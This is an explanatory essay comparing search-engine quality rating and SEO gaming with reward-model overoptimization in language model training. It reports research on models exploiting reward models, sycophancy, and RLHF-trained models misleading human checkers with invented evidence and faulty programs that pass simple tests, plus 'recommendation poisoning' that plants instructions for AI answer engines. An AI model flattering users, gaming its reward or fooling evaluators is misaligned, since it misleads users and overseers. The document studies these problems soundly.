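By about 2008, companies known as content farms were producing huge numbers of cheap articles on whatever people searched for, and Google's rules against stuffing and bought links didn't solve the problem. The Los Angeles Times' *Google changes search formula to push down ‘low-quality’ sites* (2011) named eHow as an example. Kim recalled farms that paid students 50 cents an article and published thousands of articles on each topic. These articles contained the words people searched for. Google was also judging quality partly by the number of links to a page. According to the US Department of Justice's record of his 2025 call, Nayak said that advertisers exploited this by building large sites of useless content to show ads.

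People could often tell that such an article was poor when the ranking software couldn't. Google's engineers said in a 2011 interview that they had therefore shown raters pages and asked them questions about trust, such as whether they would give the site their credit card number. The engineers then built a classifier, a program that sorts sites into groups, to match the raters' answers.

The method turns a human standard into something a computer can apply. Suppose raters say they would trust 80% of the sites whose articles are mostly original, but only 20% of the sites whose articles mostly repeat each other. Software can then use repetition as a signal and measure it on millions of sites that no rater has seen. Kim described a similar method for most of Google's signals, in which engineers fit a formula to data such as page text, clicks and raters' labels.

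Google launched the change, later known as Panda, in the United States in February 2011. It noticeably affected 11.8% of queries, according to Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011). Google checked the result against the sites people had blocked using a browser extension it had released a week earlier. The engineers hadn't used this data to build the classifier, yet Panda demoted 84% of the several dozen sites that people blocked most.

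That was a good check because it came from outside the rating program. But it covered only the most disliked sites, and only among people who had chosen to install the extension. It also couldn't show how many good sites Panda had demoted by mistake.

In August Google launched Panda in more languages, where it typically affected 6% to 9% of queries. *High-quality sites algorithm launched in additional languages* (2011) reported that Google's evaluation data showed better results in all of them. If those data came from raters, as Google's usually did, they were a weaker check than the data from the Chrome extension, because raters had also supplied Panda's standard of quality.

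Google's *More guidance on building high-quality sites* (2011) gave publishers 23 questions to ask about their own pages, including whether they would trust the article, whether it had an excessive number of ads, and whether they would expect to see it in a printed magazine. Google declined to reveal which measurements it used to estimate the answers because it didn't want people to game them.

### Borrowed reputations

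Panda made the overall quality of a site matter more. Google warned in 2011 that weak pages in one part of a site could lower the ranking of the rest. A good site can also help a new page, because Google still generally presumes that the page is about as good as the others on its site. Publishers therefore had a reason to buy or rent a good site's reputation.

In March 2024 Google (2024) announced policies against two ways of doing this, along with one against mass-produced text:

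| Tactic | Proxy it exploits | One of Google's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled content abuse | Having a page that matches each of many queries | Using AI tools to generate many pages that add nothing for users |
| Expired domain abuse | Links and standing that a previous owner earned | Casino pages on a former elementary school's site |
| Site reputation abuse | The presumption that a page is as good as the rest of its site | A "best casinos" advertising page on a medical site |

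The rule on scaled content applies however the publisher made the text, so Google doesn't have to prove that AI wrote it. The Verge Today mentioned The Hairpin, a website whose abandoned address somebody had bought and used to publish poor articles. It also reported that Google gave sites 60 days to comply with the policy on reputation abuse, while the other two policies took effect immediately. Google aimed to cut low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 40%, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google March 2024 Core Update*.

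Some publishers objected to the site reputation policy. Newspapers, for example, often run coupon pages with an outside partner and consider this a normal way to earn money. After publishers complained, the European Commission opened an investigation in November 2025 under the Digital Markets Act, a law that restrains large technology companies (The Star, *Google offers changes to spam policy to avert EU antitrust fine*, 2026).

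Since August 30, 2026, a reviewer's penalty has affected only searches made outside the European Economic Area (EEA), according to Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026). For searches inside the EEA, Google may instead treat the rented section as a separate site, so that casino pages compete with other casino pages on their merits. This deals with the proxy more directly than a penalty does, because Google stops assuming that the casino page is as good as the medical site around it. But Google says the section doesn't lose the main site's ranking signals immediately, so it may keep some of the benefit for a while. ITIF's *Google’s Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* (2026), from a US think tank, presents the change as a drawback of the European law.

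Google also published worked examples, much like those in its manual for raters. In one, a newspaper edits a coupon section, links to it from its homepage and takes responsibility for it, so Google probably wouldn't act against it. Another is an unsigned article about CBD oil that a business magazine copied from an online marketplace and didn't link to from any menu on its site. Google probably would act against that article outside the EEA. Reviewers consider several signs of editorial control, such as authorship, design and quality, and don't decide a case on any one of them.

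### What publishers took from the manual

Google said it published its rater guidelines in 2013 to be open about how it works and to help website owners understand what it looks for in a page. The second reason is still consistent with Google's repeated statement that the manual is not a guide to ranking. As Search Engine Roundtable points out, the manual describes the pages Google wants to rank, but not how its software finds them.

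Publishers searched the manual for things to add to their pages. Raters research the author of a page, so publishers added author biographies, credentials and photographs. A biography is useful if a cardiologist really wrote the article, since it tells readers and raters whom to look up. But a content farm can invent a biography with far less effort than it takes to hire a cardiologist. Raters who follow the manual should discover this when they look for independent evidence of the author's reputation, though raters in a hurry may miss it.

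Individual ratings don't set a page's rank, but biographies could still affect it indirectly if they influence many ratings and Google then fits a signal to those ratings. The common claim that adding a biography raises a page's rank by itself is unsupported unless someone has compared similar pages with and without one.

The trial evidence does support the more general belief that trustworthiness matters. Kim called Google's page quality score "incredibly important" and said that it depends mostly on the site, not the query. But the evidence doesn't support a checklist, because a publisher who knows that a signal exists still doesn't know what to change. Kim noted that leaked internal documents named parts of the ranking system without the curves and thresholds that determine how much each part counts.

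Publishers also misread their own results. In May 2011 some blamed Panda for changes in their rankings, although Google had made more than a dozen other adjustments since launching Panda and expected to make about 500 that year. A publisher who adds biographies in the same week as an adjustment could easily credit the biographies for a change in ranking that the adjustment caused.

Such claims may now be even harder to test. Many rely on rank trackers, commercial tools that send automated queries to Google and record where each page appears. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites trade press reports that Google has been showing altered results to suspected trackers since September 2026. One tracker found this on 8% of its pages, and the SEO company Ahrefs put the share at 5% to 20%, depending on the provider. A publisher using these tools could see a page rise or fall when nothing had changed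 for real users.

### A year of product reviews

*Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) measured how much SEO content reaches search results. It studied product reviews because reviewers often earn a commission when a reader follows a link and buys something. These affiliate links give reviewers a reason to recommend products and to spend money on ranking well instead of on testing.

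The researchers ran 7,392 queries such as "best headphones" and "best anvils" and collected the top 20 results, first in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. They searched Bing, DuckDuckGo, and Startpage, a privacy service that passes on Google's results. For comparison, they also searched ChatNoir, a research search engine that uses BM25 to rank a fixed collection of 200 million popular web pages. Publishers have little reason to target ChatNoir.

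| | Google (via Startpage) | Bing | DuckDuckGo | ChatNoir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results with affiliate links | 29% | 42% | 41% | 18% |
| Results that looked like reviews | 54% | 59% | 59% | 39% |
| Spam among the most frequent sites | 9% | 23% | 31% | 3% |

Only 2.35% of pages in the whole collection had affiliate links. On average, pages nearer the top of the commercial results had more of these links and were longer, easier to read and more repetitive.

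Google updated its ranking eleven times during the study, and spam sites often vanished within two weeks of an update. The number of affiliate links per page fell after the updates of September 2022, February 2023 and April 2023, but rose again between them. Some spam sites had started out looking like legitimate review sites and later switched to copying Amazon's search results in bulk. Google's results had somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the year than at the start. The largest drop was on Bing, where the number of affiliate links on the most link-heavy pages fell by almost 70% between February and August 2023, though from a much higher level. Bevendorff and colleagues couldn't tell whether Bing had acted against spam itself or had simply benefited when Google's updates made spam sites unprofitable.

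These numbers don't show that search in general got worse, because product reviews are an especially tempting target and the study began too late to compare 2023 with, say, 2013. Affiliate links aren't evidence of spam either, since careful reviewers use them too. Google's results also included more reviews than ChatNoir's, which could account for much of the difference in affiliate links. The keyword test that identified reviews was right 79% of the time.

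The evidence on text quality is weaker. The researchers measured repetitiveness by dividing the number of different words on a page by the total number of words, and found that this ratio declined over the year on every search engine. Long texts reuse more words than short ones, so a thorough review can score as badly as a padded one. The researchers also didn't ask readers which pages helped them choose.

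Research on other queries also suggests that updates have limited benefits. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) repeated searches over several months, including some for which Google had warned that good results might be lacking. Three general updates and two spam updates seemed to have no large effect on the average quality of the sites returned across all searches, though the effects could have differed for some groups of searches, such as those with warnings.

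A fixed test collection can't capture this kind of contest, because its documents never change in response to the ranking. Researchers can instead hold ranking competitions, in which authors revise their documents over several rounds and see how each version ranks. In competitions that Kurland, Tennenholtz and two colleagues reported on in 2017, authors gradually made their documents more like the ones that had ranked highest in earlier rounds. This can happen without anyone breaking a rule, but it leaves readers with a list of similar pages.

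### Manipulating AI answers

Search engines now write answers as well as rank pages, which gives publishers another result to try to influence. Companies promise to get brands mentioned in AI answers, a service they call generative engine optimization (GEO). Some publish "best of" lists that favor their clients. Others try what The Verge Today calls "recommendation poisoning", planting text that instructs a language model to remember a website as an authority. In early 2026 a BBC journalist used such tricks to get Google's AI results to rank him as the best hot-dog-eating technology journalist.

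Presumably, few other pages had covered that subject. *GEOHunter* (2026), a study of a network that produces content to influence AI answers, notes that researchers have proposed scarce information as a reason why AI assistants repeat poor sources. It also describes how such content differs from older search spam, which tries to raise a page's rank so that people will visit it. An AI answer can pass on a planted claim to people who never open the page and so have no chance to notice that it looks suspicious.

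On May 15, 2026, Google extended its definition of spam to include attempts to manipulate AI responses in Google Search. The old definition, which Search Engine Land printed beside the new one, mentioned only techniques for getting content to rank highly. Google told Search Engine Roundtable that it wanted to make clear that its spam policies apply to all of Search. The rule may be difficult to enforce because it depends on the publisher's intent. A hotel owner who puts their own hotel first on a list of the best local hotels might be trying to manipulate the AI responses, or might sincerely think it is the best.

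Planted pages can also mislead people who label AI answers. A labeler who checks a doubtful claim by searching for it may find a dozen pages that agree, all from one company. Guidelines that require a source should therefore define what makes two sources independent.

### When developers are the contestants

Language model developers also compete for rank, on public leaderboards. The best known is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, where anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the votes into a score for each model rather than each answer. Voters have no manual like Google's and choose the answer they like.

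In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena's leaderboard, where it reached second place behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta released a different version to the public. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests. The Decoder found that the experimental model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to appeal to voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). When LMArena tested the public version, it ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

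Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that the rules themselves favored large companies. Developers could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta in the weeks before Llama 4's release, and none from academic laboratories.

Choosing the best of several scores can raise a model's rank by selecting either a lucky score or a version that voters prefer. Suppose a developer enters ten equally good versions, and chance typically moves each score about 10 points up or down. The highest score will be about 15 points too high on average, but further votes on that version will remove the advantage because it came from chance. If voters really do prefer one version, further votes will confirm its lead. That lead is fair if they prefer the version because it is better,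 rather than because it uses more emoticons.

Singh and colleagues tested the effect by entering the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly objected that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was only noise. But a developer who published the higher score would still have moved past four rivals, at least until more votes came in.

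They disagreed more sharply about the size of the advantage. In the researchers' simulations, testing 10 to 20 versions raised the score by roughly 50 to 100 points. LMArena replied that those figures depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differed. It estimated that luck would add about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this gain would shrink to nothing as new votes arrived. LMArena considered any lasting gain legitimate, because a benchmark should help developers find their best model.

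Private testing also gives developers data. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received about 30%. When the researchers increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from none to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show an equal gain with human voters. Singh and colleagues had already reported that ArenaHard's results correlate closely with Arena's, which partly answers this objection.

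Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models, and LMArena was defending its product. LMArena also said it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could use it.

*Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, which sets out Arena's rules as of April 2026, addresses some of the complaints. If a developer releases a model that differs from the one it tested, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until Arena can test the public version. A score from private testing stays marked as preliminary until the released model has collected enough new votes, which should remove most of the luck from the score. Arena also keeps a public list of models it has retired from the contests.

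But developers can still test several versions privately, withdraw them and keep the results to themselves, although the researchers had asked Arena to publish every score. Arena also shares conversations with developers to help them improve their models, and developers can study the votes and try again. Google gives web publishers far less information, so a publisher has to guess why a page fell in the rankings.

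### What would publishing preference guidelines expose?

Google publishes its standard for a good page but keeps secret the methods it uses to find pages that fail. Elizabeth Reid, its head of search, defended the secrecy in a January 2026 affidavit, writing that fighting spam "depends on obscurity". In a passage reproduced in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals* (2026), she explained that spammers often buy or hack legitimate sites, and that access to Google's spam scores would let them pick the sites least likely to arouse suspicion. Reid was resisting a court order to share data with competitors, so she had reason to emphasize the danger. Still, a spam score would help a spammer much more than a definition of spam does.

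Preference guidelines are mostly definitions, which competitors could copy. A marketer who learned which kinds of source labelers trust could create pages to match, and people seeking dangerous help might study the exceptions and disguise a request as an allowed one. These risks are real but limited, since a user who reads the guidelines can't change how the model was trained. The model can learn to exploit a reward model from its scores alone, without seeing the guidelines.

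Other parts of a labeling project do need to stay secret. Developers often mix in tasks with known answers to catch careless labelers, and a labeler who can recognize those tasks will be careful only on them. The prompts in a final test also need to stay secret, because if developers train on them, a high score may show only that the model has seen the questions.

Hiding the guidelines too makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of organizations concealing part of how they evaluate models. Meta's secret chatbot standards drew criticism only after someone leaked them. Google's site reputation policy was public, so publishers could dispute it, and they won clearer criteria and an appeals process in Europe. The publishers were also protecting their own income, and the people who complain most about published preference guidelines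 may likewise have a financial interest.

It is also hard to keep a document secret when thousands of contractors need to read it, as both Google and Surge AI have found. By the time a leak exposes a bad preference rule, the developer may already have trained a model on labels that followed the rule.

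## What happens when a system is trained on the ratings that grade it?

Google uses raters' judgments to train parts of its ranking software, so the software gets much closer to those judgments than any web publisher can. In the US antitrust case, the government's expert argued that this training made Google's lead over Bing look larger than it was.

The argument was about an experiment by Google's expert, Edward Fox, on how much search quality depends on user data such as clicks. Fox reported that Google beat Bing by 3.924 points, give or take 0.328, on a version of information satisfaction (IS) that covers the top five positions on the results page. That is a large gap, since dropping Wikipedia would lower Google's score by only about half a point. Fox then retrained six parts of Google's ranking software on roughly as much user data as Bing had. Raters' scores for the retrained version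 differed from those for the original by only 0.113 points, give or take 0.117, so the true difference may have been zero. Fox divided 0.113 by 3.924 and concluded that user data accounted for 2.9% of Google's lead.

Oard replied that Google was "teaching to the test". Google had used IS ratings in training all six components, while Bing had not trained on them. Google's results would therefore suit IS raters particularly well, and its lead would be smaller on a measure that neither company had trained on. User data would account for a larger share of that smaller lead.

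This is plausible, but Oard gave no public estimate of the effect's size. Even if training on ratings had produced half of Google's lead, the share due to user data would rise only from 2.9% to 5.8%, so Oard also needed his other objections. Fox had retrained only six components, leaving out others such as spelling correction. Oard also told the US District Court for the District of Columbia that the same experiment had shown substantial, statistically significant differences on rare queries.

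Under cross-examination, Oard agreed that experiments with raters are valuable. He also said he had no preconceived notion of whether an experiment on live traffic would show a larger or smaller gap between Google and Bing. This seems somewhat at odds with his earlier argument, since teaching to the test should make the gap larger with raters than on live traffic.

The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) gave Fox's experiment little weight, but for other reasons. Google could save money by storing less data if it could do nearly as well with as little as Bing had, yet it had run no further experiments to check, and key employees had never heard of the study. Fox also couldn't account for the years of product development that Google's data had made possible. In discussing the experiment, the court didn't decide whether Google had taught to the test.

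### How ratings get into Google's ranking

Google's use of ratings varies by component. It gives both RankBrain and DeepRank a final round of training on IS ratings. For Navboost, which stores past clicks, Google sets the parameters of certain formulas to maximize the IS of the resulting rankings. Google also uses ratings to determine how QBST, which identifies words that should appear prominently on a relevant page, should contribute to the overall ranking.

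In its *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) on what Google must do to restore competition, the US District Court for the District of Columbia described another component, RankEmbed, as a deep-learning system that can find a suitable page even if the query lacks some of the right words. Google trains RankEmbed on a portion of 70 days of search logs and on the same rater scores that Google uses to measure the quality of its results. RankEmbed learns from a hundredth of the data that earlier ranking models needed, yet produces better results. If Google judged "better" by IS, some of that improvement may only be a closer fit to raters' opinions. The court ordered Google to share RankEmbed's click and query data with competitors, but the plaintiffs conceded that Google could keep the ratings to itself.

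Training on ratings does harm only where raters and users want different things. For example, raters sometimes undervalue recent results, and a component trained on their ratings will learn to do the same, which may even raise its IS score. Testing it on new queries wouldn't expose the problem, because the new raters would probably make the same mistake.

Google has some evidence from outside the ratings, besides the link between IS and how much people search. In 2020 it tested the effect of making search worse by one IS point for about three months, and found an associated fall of 0.66% to 0.99% in global search revenue. But Google did this by weakening large parts of the ranking, so the test doesn't show whether a point gained by training on ratings is worth as much to users. In a 2021 document that Oard quoted, Google told staff to treat IS as an approximation and "always look for real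 user value".

The way Google builds its ranking also limits how far the ranking can adapt to raters. Most of its signals are simple enough for engineers to inspect and repair, according to the US Department of Justice's record of the call with HJ Kim. A ranking system can also only reorder existing pages, whereas a language model writes its own answers, so training can push it toward kinds of answer that no labeler has judged.

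### Measuring overoptimization

Developers had often seen language models get worse when trained too hard against a reward model, a problem called overoptimization. Measuring it properly would have taken a huge number of human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labelers with software in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

The researchers took a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and treated its scores as the truth. For each pair of answers, this "gold" model chose the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of these choices. The smaller models learned to predict the gold model's choices, much as an ordinary reward model learns to predict those of human labelers. The researchers then optimized answers against a small model's score and checked how the gold model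 scored them.

The simplest way to optimize is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers to a prompt and the reward model picks its favorite. A larger n means stronger optimization. To measure its strength, Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence, which is zero if the answers come out with the same probabilities as before and grows as the process favors answers that used to be rare. For best-of-n it is log n - (n-1)/n, where log is the natural logarithm. They called its square root d and found that the true reward, meaning the gold model's score, followed this curve:

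R = d(α - βd)

R is the improvement over the original model's average answer. The number α determines how quickly optimization helps at the start, and β determines how quickly the damage builds up. Both depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the curve gives:

| d | Answers to choose from (n) | Initial benefit (αd) | Damage (βd²) | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 6 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
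| 2 | About 150 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | About 22,000 | 3 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | About 24 million | 4 | 4 | 0 |

True reward peaks at d = 2. By d = 4, the chosen answer is no better on average than one picked at random. The small reward model's score rises throughout, so a developer who watches only that score won't see the decline.

Gao and colleagues worked out the curve from experiments with n up to 1,000, and it still fit when they tested it up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the usual way of training against a reward model, they found a similar formula, R = d(α - β log d), with different values of α and β. Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the true reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data helped substantially, but going over the same data four times didn't help.

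Developers often add a penalty to keep a model from changing too much during training. In these experiments, the penalty only had the same effect on true reward as stopping the training early, though the researchers cautioned that this result could depend heavily on their settings.

### Why optimization starts to hurt

Random error in a reward model can't easily explain the downturn. Suppose a score is an answer's true quality plus random noise, both follow a bell curve, and quality has four times the variance of the noise. Answers that score 10 points above the mean will then average 8 points above it in true quality. Choosing higher-scoring answers therefore raises quality by less than it raises the score, but quality keeps rising on average, however far the developer pushes the score.

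Gao and colleagues therefore mainly blamed answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit. That works until optimization produces answers longer than any in the data, and then the score keeps going up as the answers get worse. In related experiments, they had seen models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

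Careless clicks by labelers mostly slow the model's improvement, but a bias they share, such as a slight preference for long answers, pushes the model in the wrong direction.

### What later experiments added

Training directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fit results from these methods, using GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for the true reward. A quadratic curve in d, which Gao and colleagues had found for best-of-n, fit about as well. The rise and fall therefore looks well established, though there is still doubt about its exact form.

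Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for how the damage depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proposed one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows with the square root of the smaller of two quantities, the KL divergence and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Once the KL divergence exceeds roughly that logarithm, further optimization brings no reliable gain. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the useful KL divergence by only about 2.3.

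A test of the theory on newer models used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to supply the "true" preferences. Reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. The peak gain followed the predicted curve closely. For the smallest model, the curve accounted for 99.2% of the variation, but a plain logarithm did almost as well, at 99.0%, while a straight line accounted for 57.1%.

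Either way, the returns on more data shrink quickly. If the gain were proportional to the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by about 40%. The same pattern held, with a slightly looser fit, when Aouad and colleagues added enough random noise to change about a third of the labels. They noted that the rule still needs to be tested with human preferences and with actual training of a language model, since they had only selected or reweighted answers a model had already written.

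None of these experiments covers mistakes by the labelers. Gao and colleagues called this the main limitation of their work, because their gold model was right by definition. A real labeler can prefer a worse answer, and a reward model that imitates the labeler perfectly will reward that answer.

### Length, agreement and persuasion

Length is the most obvious feature for a model to exploit. Labelers often disagree about it, but if they prefer long answers even modestly on average, the reward model can learn to score those answers higher. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, correcting for length changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence but didn't reduce overoptimization, and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as length.

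Models also learn to agree with the user, which is called sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in five AI assistants. The paper also found that labelers in existing preference data were more likely to choose an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Preference training can make sycophancy worse, as OpenAI suspected when it withdrew its GPT-4o update. But it isn't the only cause, since the researchers found some sycophancy before reinforcement learning began.

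Sycophancy was still common two years later. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 leading models and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Participants rated the sycophantic answers as higher in quality and trusted the model more. If they had been labelers, their honest ratings would have trained a model to flatter them.

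Labelers can also fail to notice that an answer is wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people check models' answers to questions about long passages and solutions to programming problems, allowing three to ten minutes for each. The researchers knew which answers were correct. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as right rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs.

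The trained models picked out or invented supporting evidence for wrong answers and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried, though nobody had asked them to deceive anyone. Training had favored whatever people approved of, and under time pressure a convincing mistake gets about as much approval as a correct answer. People with an hour for each answer would presumably catch more of the errors, but many real labelers don't get that long either.

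### How this differs from search engine optimization

Publishers who optimize for Google and models that train on a reward model both exploit a proxy for quality, but a model can do it much more efficiently:

| | Web publisher | Google's ranking software | Language model in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Pages and links | Formulas and trained components | The answers the model writes |
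| Feedback | A position in the results, which other changes also affect | Raters' grades on sampled queries | A score for each answer it tries |
| Speed | Usually days to months | One round of testing or retraining at a time | Many thousands of scored answers in one training run |
| Who can see the effect | Anybody who searches | Anybody who searches | Only the developer until release |

A publisher has to guess how the scoring works, but could guess much better with the right data. According to the US Department of Justice's record of a call with Pandu Nayak, he thought just hundreds of queries with their results could be enough to approximate certain Google signals and train an imitation. Nayak was discussing what competitors could do with data Google might have to share, so he had reason to stress the risk. Still, a publisher with such an imitation could test thousands of pages before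 publishing one, roughly as a language model tries out responses in training.

Publishers have the advantage of understanding what they are doing. They can read Google's spam policies, hire experts and plan around the next update. Gao and colleagues thought their models weren't capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, but warned that future models might be, in which case the paper's formulas could fail.

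Outsiders can see what publishers do to search results. Nayak recalled reports that Google's top result for "did the Holocaust occur" came from a Holocaust denier. Anyone could have checked by typing the query, and Google changed its ranking so that reliable pages came first. With a language model, outsiders can see the finished product but usually not the reward model or earlier versions. A user who gets a flattering answer can't tell whether the model would have flattered someone with the opposite opinion just as much. Researchers can find out by asking the same question with each opinion stated, but only for questions they think to test.

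The developer, however, has far more control over its model than Google has over publishers. It can stop a training run, go back to an earlier version, or replace the reward model. These powers help only if the developer notices that something has gone wrong.

### Do the defenses work?

One defense is to test the model with people who produced none of its training data, as OpenAI did in part with InstructGPT. This can reveal whether the model has adapted to the quirks of particular labelers. But if the new evaluators follow the same guidelines with the same ten minutes per answer, the persuasive errors that fooled the original labelers will probably fool the new evaluators too.

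Testers therefore need something the labelers didn't have, such as more time, expert knowledge or an answer key. Wen and colleagues could detect the problem because they compared people's approval with the correct answers. A developer could do the same at several points during training, using a sample of questions with known answers. If approval goes up while accuracy stays flat, the model is learning to persuade. The comparison can also show when to stop training, which the reward model's score can't do because it keeps rising. But if a developer uses this test to choose among dozens of versions, the test will gradually become another target. Search researchers may have done this with the TREC collection for which Parry and colleagues collected new judgments.

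Another defense is to collect fresh labels on the model's new answers and train a new reward model on them. If the answers have become absurdly long, labelers can then see and reject them. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming that each new reward model starts the curve afresh. Splitting a total distance d into k rounds then adds βd log k to the true reward. With α = 1, β = 0.25 and d = 4, their formula for reinforcement learning gives a true reward of about 2.6 for one round and 4 for four rounds.

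That estimate is optimistic. The researchers hadn't tested it, and they expected it to fail if the rounds became too short. It also assumes that labelers can recognize a bad answer. This is reasonable for excessive length, but much less so for a wrong answer that the model has learned to make convincing. Labelers who can't spot the error would reward it again when they provide fresh labels.

Developers can also revise the guidelines, for example by telling labelers not to favor an answer for its length or for agreeing with the user. This helps when labelers can see the fault but didn't know to count it. The revision doesn't affect the model until the developer collects new labels under the revised rule, removes or corrects the old ones, and retrains. Google faces a similar delay when it revises its manual, but the old grades don't keep affecting a ranking change that has already passed its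 tests unless Google trains on them.

A new rule won't correct every mistake. A labeler who approves a faulty program after five minutes already believes it works, so telling them to prefer correct programs won't change their choice. Telling them to run the program on three difficult inputs might, if they have the tools and are paid for the extra time.

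## Can a language model apply the guidelines in place of people?

Careful checking by people is slow and expensive, so some companies now give the guidelines to a language model and let it judge instead. Microsoft was early to do this. Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2023) report in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* that Microsoft has used language models, together with expert raters, for most of Bing's offline measurements since late 2022.

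### Searchers set the standard at Bing

Microsoft tested the model against people's feedback on their own searches, rather than by how often it agreed with paid raters. Employees, contractors and members of the public marked results as good, neutral or bad soon after searching, with the whole results page in front of them. Microsoft also recorded what they were looking for, where they were and the date. This gave about 2.5 million pairs of results in which the searcher had liked one better. A rater or a model counts as accurate if it scores that result above the other.

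| Who judged | Accuracy | Speed (results judged in a given time) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical crowd raters | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
| Best crowd raters | 19% higher | A fifteenth | 5 times |
| Microsoft employees | 24% higher | A hundredth | 8 times |
| GPT-4 | 28% higher | 10 times | A twentieth |

Although the employees were mainly scientists and engineers who work on search measurement, GPT-4 predicted searchers' preferences slightly better than they did. However, Microsoft published only relative figures. It had also chosen the model's instructions because the resulting ratings agreed with searchers' feedback, while typical crowd raters had little training.

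The model's agreement with human assessors depended heavily on its instructions. Thomas and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge 3,000 documents from an older TREC collection, using 32 versions of a prompt. Its kappa with the TREC assessors ranged from 0.20 to 0.64. Having the model score topicality and trustworthiness separately before giving an overall grade raised kappa by 0.21 on average. Asking it to imagine five judges lowered kappa by 0.13. Telling the model it was a "search quality rater", a phrase from Google's manual, lowered kappa by 0.04.

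The researchers then took the prompt with the highest kappa and reworded it 42 times without changing its meaning. Kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.72 across these versions. One of the best was one of the most casual, with a scale that read "0 = no match, 1 = some match, 2 = great match". Nothing about the wordings showed in advance which would do well. A paraphrase could move GPT-4 from about the level of agreement between two groups of trained assessors (0.52 in an earlier TREC study) to well above it, whereas five extra pages of guidelines had hardly changed how Webber's two interns judged documents.

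### UMBRELA at TREC

Microsoft used a private version of GPT-4, so other researchers couldn't repeat the work exactly. In 2024, Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues released *UMBRELA*, a free tool that reproduces the method with a public model. TREC tried it that year in its track on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds passages and a language model writes an answer from them.

*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) compared judgments by UMBRELA, running on GPT-4o, with those of NIST's assessors on the first step, finding passages. Nineteen teams submitted 77 sets of results. The assessors judged passages for 27 topics in the usual way, and UMBRELA judged the same passages.

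Averaged over the topics, the model's and the assessors' judgments produced very similar rankings of the systems, with a Kendall's tau of 0.890 on nDCG@20, which scores the first 20 results. This means the two rankings ordered about one pair of systems in 18 differently. On single topics, tau averaged only 0.553, or more than one pair in five. The differences partly cancel over many topics, as they do between human assessors, but a team that wants to know which queries its system handles badly has less reason to trust the model's judgments.

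Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA can replace assessors for comparing systems. They also tried having UMBRELA discard passages it labeled irrelevant before the assessors saw them, which cut the number to judge by about 40%. Having assessors judge the remaining passages didn't seem to bring the ranking any closer to the fully manual one. But they had no second set of human judgments for the same topics, so they couldn't tell whether another assessor would have done better than 0.553.

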